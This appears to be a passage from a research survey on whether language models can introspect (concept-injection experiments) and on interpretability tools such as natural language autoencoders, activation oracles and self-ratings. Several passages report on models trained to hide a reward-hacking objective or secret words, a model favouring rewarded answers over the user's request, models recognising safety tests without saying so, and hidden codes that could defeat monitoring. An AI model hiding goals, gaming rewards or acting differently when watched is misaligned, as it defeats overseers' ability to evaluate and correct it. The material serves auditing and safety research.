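Counting "yes" answers to unrelated questions, as Lindsey did, could miss this effect. Suppose injection halves the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" on every question. If "yes" scores 8 below "no" on "Is the Earth flat?", halving the gap to 4 raises the chance of "yes" from 0.03% to only 1.8%. If the gap is 2 on the question about injected thoughts, halving it to 1 raises the chance of "yes" from 12% to 27%. The second question seems much more sensitive to injection, although injection halved both gaps.

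The post therefore compares the scores themselves in 14 open models. On average, injection moved answers to the question about thoughts towards "yes" no more than it moved answers to factual questions, but individual models differed widely in both directions. The post also reversed the questions, asking whether this was a trial without an injection and whether the Earth is round. Several models then moved towards "no" on the factual questions, as the theory predicts, but others did not.

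There is further evidence that injections make small models more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that this shift fully explained Llama 3.1 8B's apparent ability to detect injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same for that model, using questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, but notes that larger models may differ.

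Shrinking the gap cannot be the whole explanation, because it can raise the chance of "yes" to at most 50%, well below Gemma's detection rate for "trees". It also cannot explain how a model could identify where an injection happened. Hahami and colleagues found that the same Llama model could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection, with up to 88% accuracy compared with 10% by chance, but only when the injection was in an early layer. Yes-or-no answers from small models are therefore poor evidence of detection, even though those models contain usable information about the change.

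### Noticing something without knowing what

A model may detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9% of trials at any layer.

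When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas partial access to the injected concept should have led to guesses related to it.

Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change identification without changing detection much. When they replaced the model's turn before the question, originally "Ok", with the concept, Qwen's rate of correct identification at one layer rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, detection was almost unchanged, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Its correct guesses also came later in the answer than its wrong ones. These results suggest that Qwen first detects a disturbance and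 then guesses the content, and that the vector's continuing effect on its words helps it guess.

The mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* supports the same conclusion. The post injected a vector for one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked whether the model detected a thought about another, such as "oceans". None of the 14 models answered "yes" significantly more often when the question named the injected concept.

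The detection is also less clear than the false positive rate suggests. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At the more selective layers, it detected its own injections more often than it gave any of the false answers, but the false answers were still common. At one of these layers, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

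### How much the prompt matters

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only from what its earlier activations had stored. With a plain prompt, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After the researchers added a document explaining how a language model might access its earlier activations, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

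A model can do well on this test without an accurate explanation of the injection. With the same document, average accuracy across the two kinds of trial was 70% when the prompt correctly described the injection, but 84% when it falsely said that the researchers had finetuned the model's weights. Accuracy was also 84% when the researchers added meaningless filler text and asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. A model could answer this question from the concept's ordinary effect on its processing, without recognising that anyone had interfered. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

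The effect of injection also seems to depend on how uncertain the model is. Injection barely affected questions with obvious answers, but it raised the chance of a "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest rise on the introspection question was 39.1 points.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They measured how much information its choices carried about the true concept, out of a maximum of 3.17 bits. With the accurate description, adding the explanatory document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt gave 1.66 bits. They took these readings from the model's later layers, before the signal faded near the output.

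This result is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion, because information about a concept can persist in a model's activations and influence its choice of number without the model recognising that someone put the concept there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and detection was no better than chance with the prompt that gave the most information about the concept.

### Telling altered activations from odd prompts

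In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a condition in which the prompt is unusual but the researchers don't alter the model's activations. Before describing the experiment, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

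They first gave the models Lindsey's two options, an injected thought or nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did well on Lindsey's version of the task, with few false positives, but often described the obsessive prompt as an injected thought. That mistake is fairly understandable, since neither option describes the prompt properly.

The researchers then offered "a manipulation of the text" as a third option. Llama performed near chance and chose "an injected thought" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result and failed the three-way test. The models' success with two options is therefore not evidence that they specifically detect altered activations. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models from Lindsey's study because outsiders cannot access their activations.

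A model that fails the three-way test may still be aware of its own states. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could represent its state correctly without knowing what caused it. They also expect that researchers could train a model to pass the test.

### What counts as introspection

Some of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* compares several definitions. The least demanding, proposed by Comșa and Shanahan, requires only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process connect the two. Critics find this too weak because it would count a thermometer as introspecting, since its reading is accurate and depends causally on the state of its sensor.

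Song and colleagues add that a model could satisfy the light definition by reading its own earlier answers, which anyone else could do equally well. They instead require privileged access, which means the model's process must be more reliable than any that an outsider with no special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation.

Lindsey sets four criteria for counting a model's report about its own state as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the state must influence it internally, not through the model's own written output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey calls this last criterion metacognitive representation and says that his experiments provide only indirect evidence for it. He argues that an impulse to write "bread" isn't enough for a model to answer a yes-or-no question about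 unexpected thoughts, so the model must first register that something is unusual.

Singh and colleagues object that a simpler mechanism could do the same. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be reliable and use information that isn't in the text, but the program would represent nothing about its own processing, so they require a second-order process.

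The activity of the gates in Gemma could represent something like "my state fits the context", or the gates could be a more elaborate version of the threshold, so they don't establish whether the model notices changes to its own activations.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of that change into an answer. This definition is reasonable for practical purposes, such as finding out whether a model can notice that someone is steering it. But it doesn't justify the stronger idea that the model observes its own thoughts, which Singh and colleagues say terms like "introspective awareness" encourage.

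Training doesn't include injected vectors, so it is also unclear why it would produce this ability. Detecting combinations of ideas that don't fit the context might help a model predict text, and Lindsey suggests that an anomaly detector may explain his main result. But *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* asks why the model would treat the anomaly as a fact about itself rather than about the author whose text it is predicting.

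### Results that would separate the explanations

The location experiments count against the explanation that injection only blurs a model's answers, because a model could not then locate the injection among ten positions. To show that a model detects altered activations rather than anomalies in general, researchers would need it to pass the three-way test without training for it, on kinds of odd prompt and injection that they had not used to choose the settings. To show that it can also identify the change, they would need its answers in the mismatch test to depend on which concept they had injected, or its wrong guesses to resemble that concept.

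*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a related test for models that process images. For example, researchers inject the concept "airplane" while a model processes a picture of a laptop. The model has to name the main object in the picture, say whether it detects an injection, and name the injected thought. It succeeds only if it detects the injection, names the airplane as the thought, and does not report seeing an airplane. The test would show whether the model can distinguish an injected concept from its input, though a first-order process could be enough for that.

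Evidence for a second-order process would have to come from the model's internals. Singh and colleagues suggest separating the proposed content of a signal from the cue that triggers it. To test whether a signal represents an injection, researchers could lengthen an activation without injecting anything, and inject a concept without lengthening the activation. A signal that responded only to length would be a threshold on length rather than a representation of the injection, even if the model's reports had been accurate.

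A signal that meant "my processing is abnormal" should also respond to many kinds of disturbance, and the model should use it for more than answering questions about injected thoughts. For example, researchers could suppress the gates in Gemma while the model worked on an ordinary problem. If the model then checked its work more carefully or expressed more doubt, that would be evidence for a second-order process. If it only became more likely to say "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, that would suggest the gates mainly control that answer.

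## Turning activations into sentences

Concept injection relies on whatever ability a model already has to report on its activations. Researchers can also train a language model to describe activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a way to do this without examples of correct descriptions.

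### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which an activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages about the activation. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. It is cut off after the layer that the activation came from, and has a learned linear map (plus a constant) at the end.

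If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of discrete words and the error has no gradient with respect to the choice of word. In the open-model version, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with below-average error more likely.

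If both halves start as unmodified copies of the model, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both halves on these lists, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style helped keep the text readable.

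### Words in place of latents

An NLA can describe an activation with any sentences that fit in about 500 tokens, while an SAE is limited to the directions in its dictionary. Nobody has to label the NLA's sentences afterwards, and they can describe a combination that no dictionary has a latent for, such as a user who writes in English but seems to be Russian.

The drawback of using whole language models for both halves is that nobody can trace a phrase in an NLA's description back to the part of the activation that produced it. With an SAE, a researcher can calculate which part of an activation switched on a latent, and that latent always adds the same direction. The NLA's verbaliser might also add its own inference, such as "France" when the activation represents only "Paris".

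A good reconstruction also does not show that the text is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose texts about dogs always give the activation (1, 0) and texts about cats always give (0, 1). If the verbaliser writes "cats" for the first and "dogs" for the second, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back, the score is perfect even though every description is false. Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, that consistently relabelling the text in this way leaves every reconstruction score unchanged.

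### Testing the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether another model could answer questions about a text from the NLA's descriptions alone. Scores on all five tests rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, accuracy at classifying texts rose from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they don't show that an NLA is necessary.

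Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model holds but can't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions. Mossing works at Anthropic, and Bazzani did the work in its fellowship programme.

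Editing a description gives a causal test. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. Opus then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

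That vector might just have promoted the word "mouse". In another experiment, a prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a vector that made odd answers more common, although the edit did not tell the model to choose odd numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the vector may still work like an added instruction, so the result doesn't show that the model had a belief about rewards.

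NLAs have also led researchers to facts they could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply, so the team suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

### The auditing benchmark

The team also returned to the hidden-objective exercise, in which searching the training data had been a strong alternative to SAEs. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford paper that lists 52 biases in the models that score AI responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor wins if it discovers that the target knowingly exploits such biases.

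Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA's training text didn't include the Oxford documents, but its two halves began as copies of the target, so their weights already contained what the target had learned. The verbaliser may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation, though this may not matter to an auditor if the answer is right.

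The choice of layer also helped. Earlier work had found a feature for these biases just before the middle of the model, and the researchers trained the NLA there. Explanations from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connects them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

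Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. To look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each token. They counted the model as aware of the test if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions.

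By this measure, Opus was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although it never mentioned this. The rate was 26% on problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.ai. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Opus never expressed any suspicion.

The percentages depend heavily on the rule. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also misses cases. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer, it openly voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

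They checked the measure in two other ways. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised it on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise. These results show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the difference could be the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark. A description that names SWE-bench may mean only that the model recognises the format, without believing that it is being watched.

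### Invented details

In the rabbit example, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's work showing that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details.

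Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their NLAs' descriptions stayed roughly flat during training. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more, on average. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and confirm important findings by other methods.

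Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet a judge given only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time.

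Descriptions can be useful but unreliable because the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on their gist. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA, one at a time, and found that reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses content that the activation is known to contain. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected reconstruction, but hiding the content words ruined it.

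Denamganaï tested how useful an NLA is for monitoring a model. A judge read a description of one activation near the end of a conversation and had to pick the true account of the conversation from a list. The judge did well when the false accounts came from other conversations, but much worse when they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed. On a scale where 0% is a judge with irrelevant evidence and 100% is a perfect judge, it then scored 12% with descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma 3 12B. With the transcript instead, it scored 92% to 100%. A probe on Qwen's activation did little better than the descriptions, so the activation may not hold much of this detail in an easily readable form.

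A more important test concerned whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. Denamganaï determined this by running each model again without the hint. A probe could detect the hint's influence in both models' activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing also had little success improving NLAs on a similar test with Qwen3-8B, and suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe suggests that, at least in the other two models, the activations do hold this information and the NLA leaves it out.

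Two groups have tried to reduce the number of made-up claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but longer training made the descriptions vague. The method also can't directly reward accurate claims about the model's reasoning, because nobody knows the correct answers to check them against.

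In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero. Without the noisy copy, the reconstructor's best estimate is therefore no better than before, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true description. With the noisy copy, "horizontal" helps the reconstructor remove the noise, so the verbaliser is rewarded. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

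### Borrowed style and private codes

The descriptions get their initial style from Claude's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt for these guesses "deliberately leads the witness". Zhang and Turner tested how much the guesses matter by changing them. In one run, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, presumably because the sentence took up space without helping reconstruction.

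In another run, they told Claude to make only false statements. The NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 after a normal start, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. After the normal start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The FVE may have stayed high partly because Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each guess, which is about the last token, reached 0.67. The training therefore removes useless additions but doesn't correct false descriptions that contain enough clues.

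The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which words carry information that a human reader wouldn't get from them. In early runs without the warm start, Anthropic's researchers sometimes saw the text become garbled while the score rose. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the passages and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. These tests wouldn't expose a code like the swapped cats and dogs, because a paraphrase preserves the false meaning.

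An independent reconstructor can expose such a code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial texts with known contents. In all five standard runs, reconstruction came to depend on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of. For the released Qwen NLA, Denamganaï found that the Gemma NLA's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own. In the reverse test, Gemma's own reconstructor did better, so the two parts of the Gemma NLA do seem to share some private conventions. Those conventions don't explain the failure to separate true accounts from false ones, because it affected both NLAs.

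### Cost and reuse

Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 H100 chips. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical.

Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of many neighbouring activations. This made it easier to find fabrications that ran through a whole passage, but harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

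Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA trained on an original model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions, so auditors can at least reuse it. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions trained to hide a word, and the NLA's descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most versions.

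### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA's description may leave out what a researcher wants to know. An Activation Oracle answers questions instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation v into the oracle's residual stream at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The added vector has the same norm as the activation h already there. The prompt continues with a question, such as whether a text is positive. The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the tokens just before or after the activations. Training one for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on an H100 GPU.

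The oracles were tested on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models give hints about a word but never say it, and the oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracles scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

An oracle might succeed by text inversion, that is, by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions about the person correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The facts weren't in the text, so the oracles must have found some of them in the activations. *Selecting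 The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives similar evidence for NLAs. When researchers ran the same text through three models with different secret words, the NLA's answers differed between models.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that text inversion still makes many other tests of oracles hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles often guess without expressing doubt. A question can also lead an oracle to invent a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes to a question's wording moved scores by up to 10%. An NLA isn't asked a question, so its mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked about Russian.

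### Whether models explain themselves best

NLAs and oracles usually start as copies of the model they describe. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether that matters. The researchers trained models to explain features and other aspects of the computation in various target models. A copy of each target explained it best, even compared with a more capable model. Self-explanation also needed only 0.8% as many training examples to match a method that looks up the most similar known example.

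This result could come from a copy sharing the target's representations, which is a simpler explanation than models having privileged access to their own processing. A copy uses the same directions for the same features, so if (0.6, 0.8) represents "river" in the target, it already does in the copy. Another model might use (0.8, −0.6) and would have to learn the translation. The same study found that models explained a target better the more similar they were to it, as expected if this explanation is right. Training also changes the explainer, so it is no longer exactly the same model as the target.

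Shared directions can't directly explain the next result, which doesn't involve activations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' written explanations of their own answers with explanations from models in other families that gave the same answers. The self-explanations were more useful for predicting what the model would do on other questions, even when the other explainer was stronger. This held for the Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning to use. However, a model learns both to answer and to explain from the same training, so a closely related model might explain its answers just as well. The comparison didn't include explanations from models in the same family. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a contrary result, in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than another model's. Sampling temperature is a setting for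 how random a model's word choices are.

### Ratings from 0 to 9

The simplest way to get a description of a model's state is to ask the model for a numerical rating, as developers do when they assess their models' welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect later turns.

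The researchers read each probe over the model's reply before the question, and again at the token where the model was about to give its rating. Among the cases with a positive and statistically significant link, the earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings and the later one 13.6%. Over a conversation, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe readings before the question fell.

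Asking the model about its feelings changes what the probe measures. Martorell and Bianchi compared the start of the answer with the start of the model's next ordinary reply, so both readings came from the same kind of token. The question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about feelings.

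The later reading also has a built-in advantage because the model computes the rating from the activations at that token, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to give. Consistent with this, the probe's link with the happiness rating and the other ratings was much weaker after the question about length.

Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, so the ratings aren't arbitrary. But a rating was linked most strongly to the probe for its own concept in only 9 of the 32, compared with the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. Models' ratings of themselves were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models were no better at matching the earlier reading.

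The probes could be at fault, since they may measure the emotional tone of a reply rather than an inner state. Martorell and Bianchi answer that a rating is a poor measure if it doesn't follow even the tone of the preceding reply. A high happiness rating therefore gives some information about the model's activations while it answers the question, but very little about the conversation the question was meant to assess.

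Not every self-rating fails this way. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on Gemma's confidence, the rating was influenced by a signal that existed before the question.
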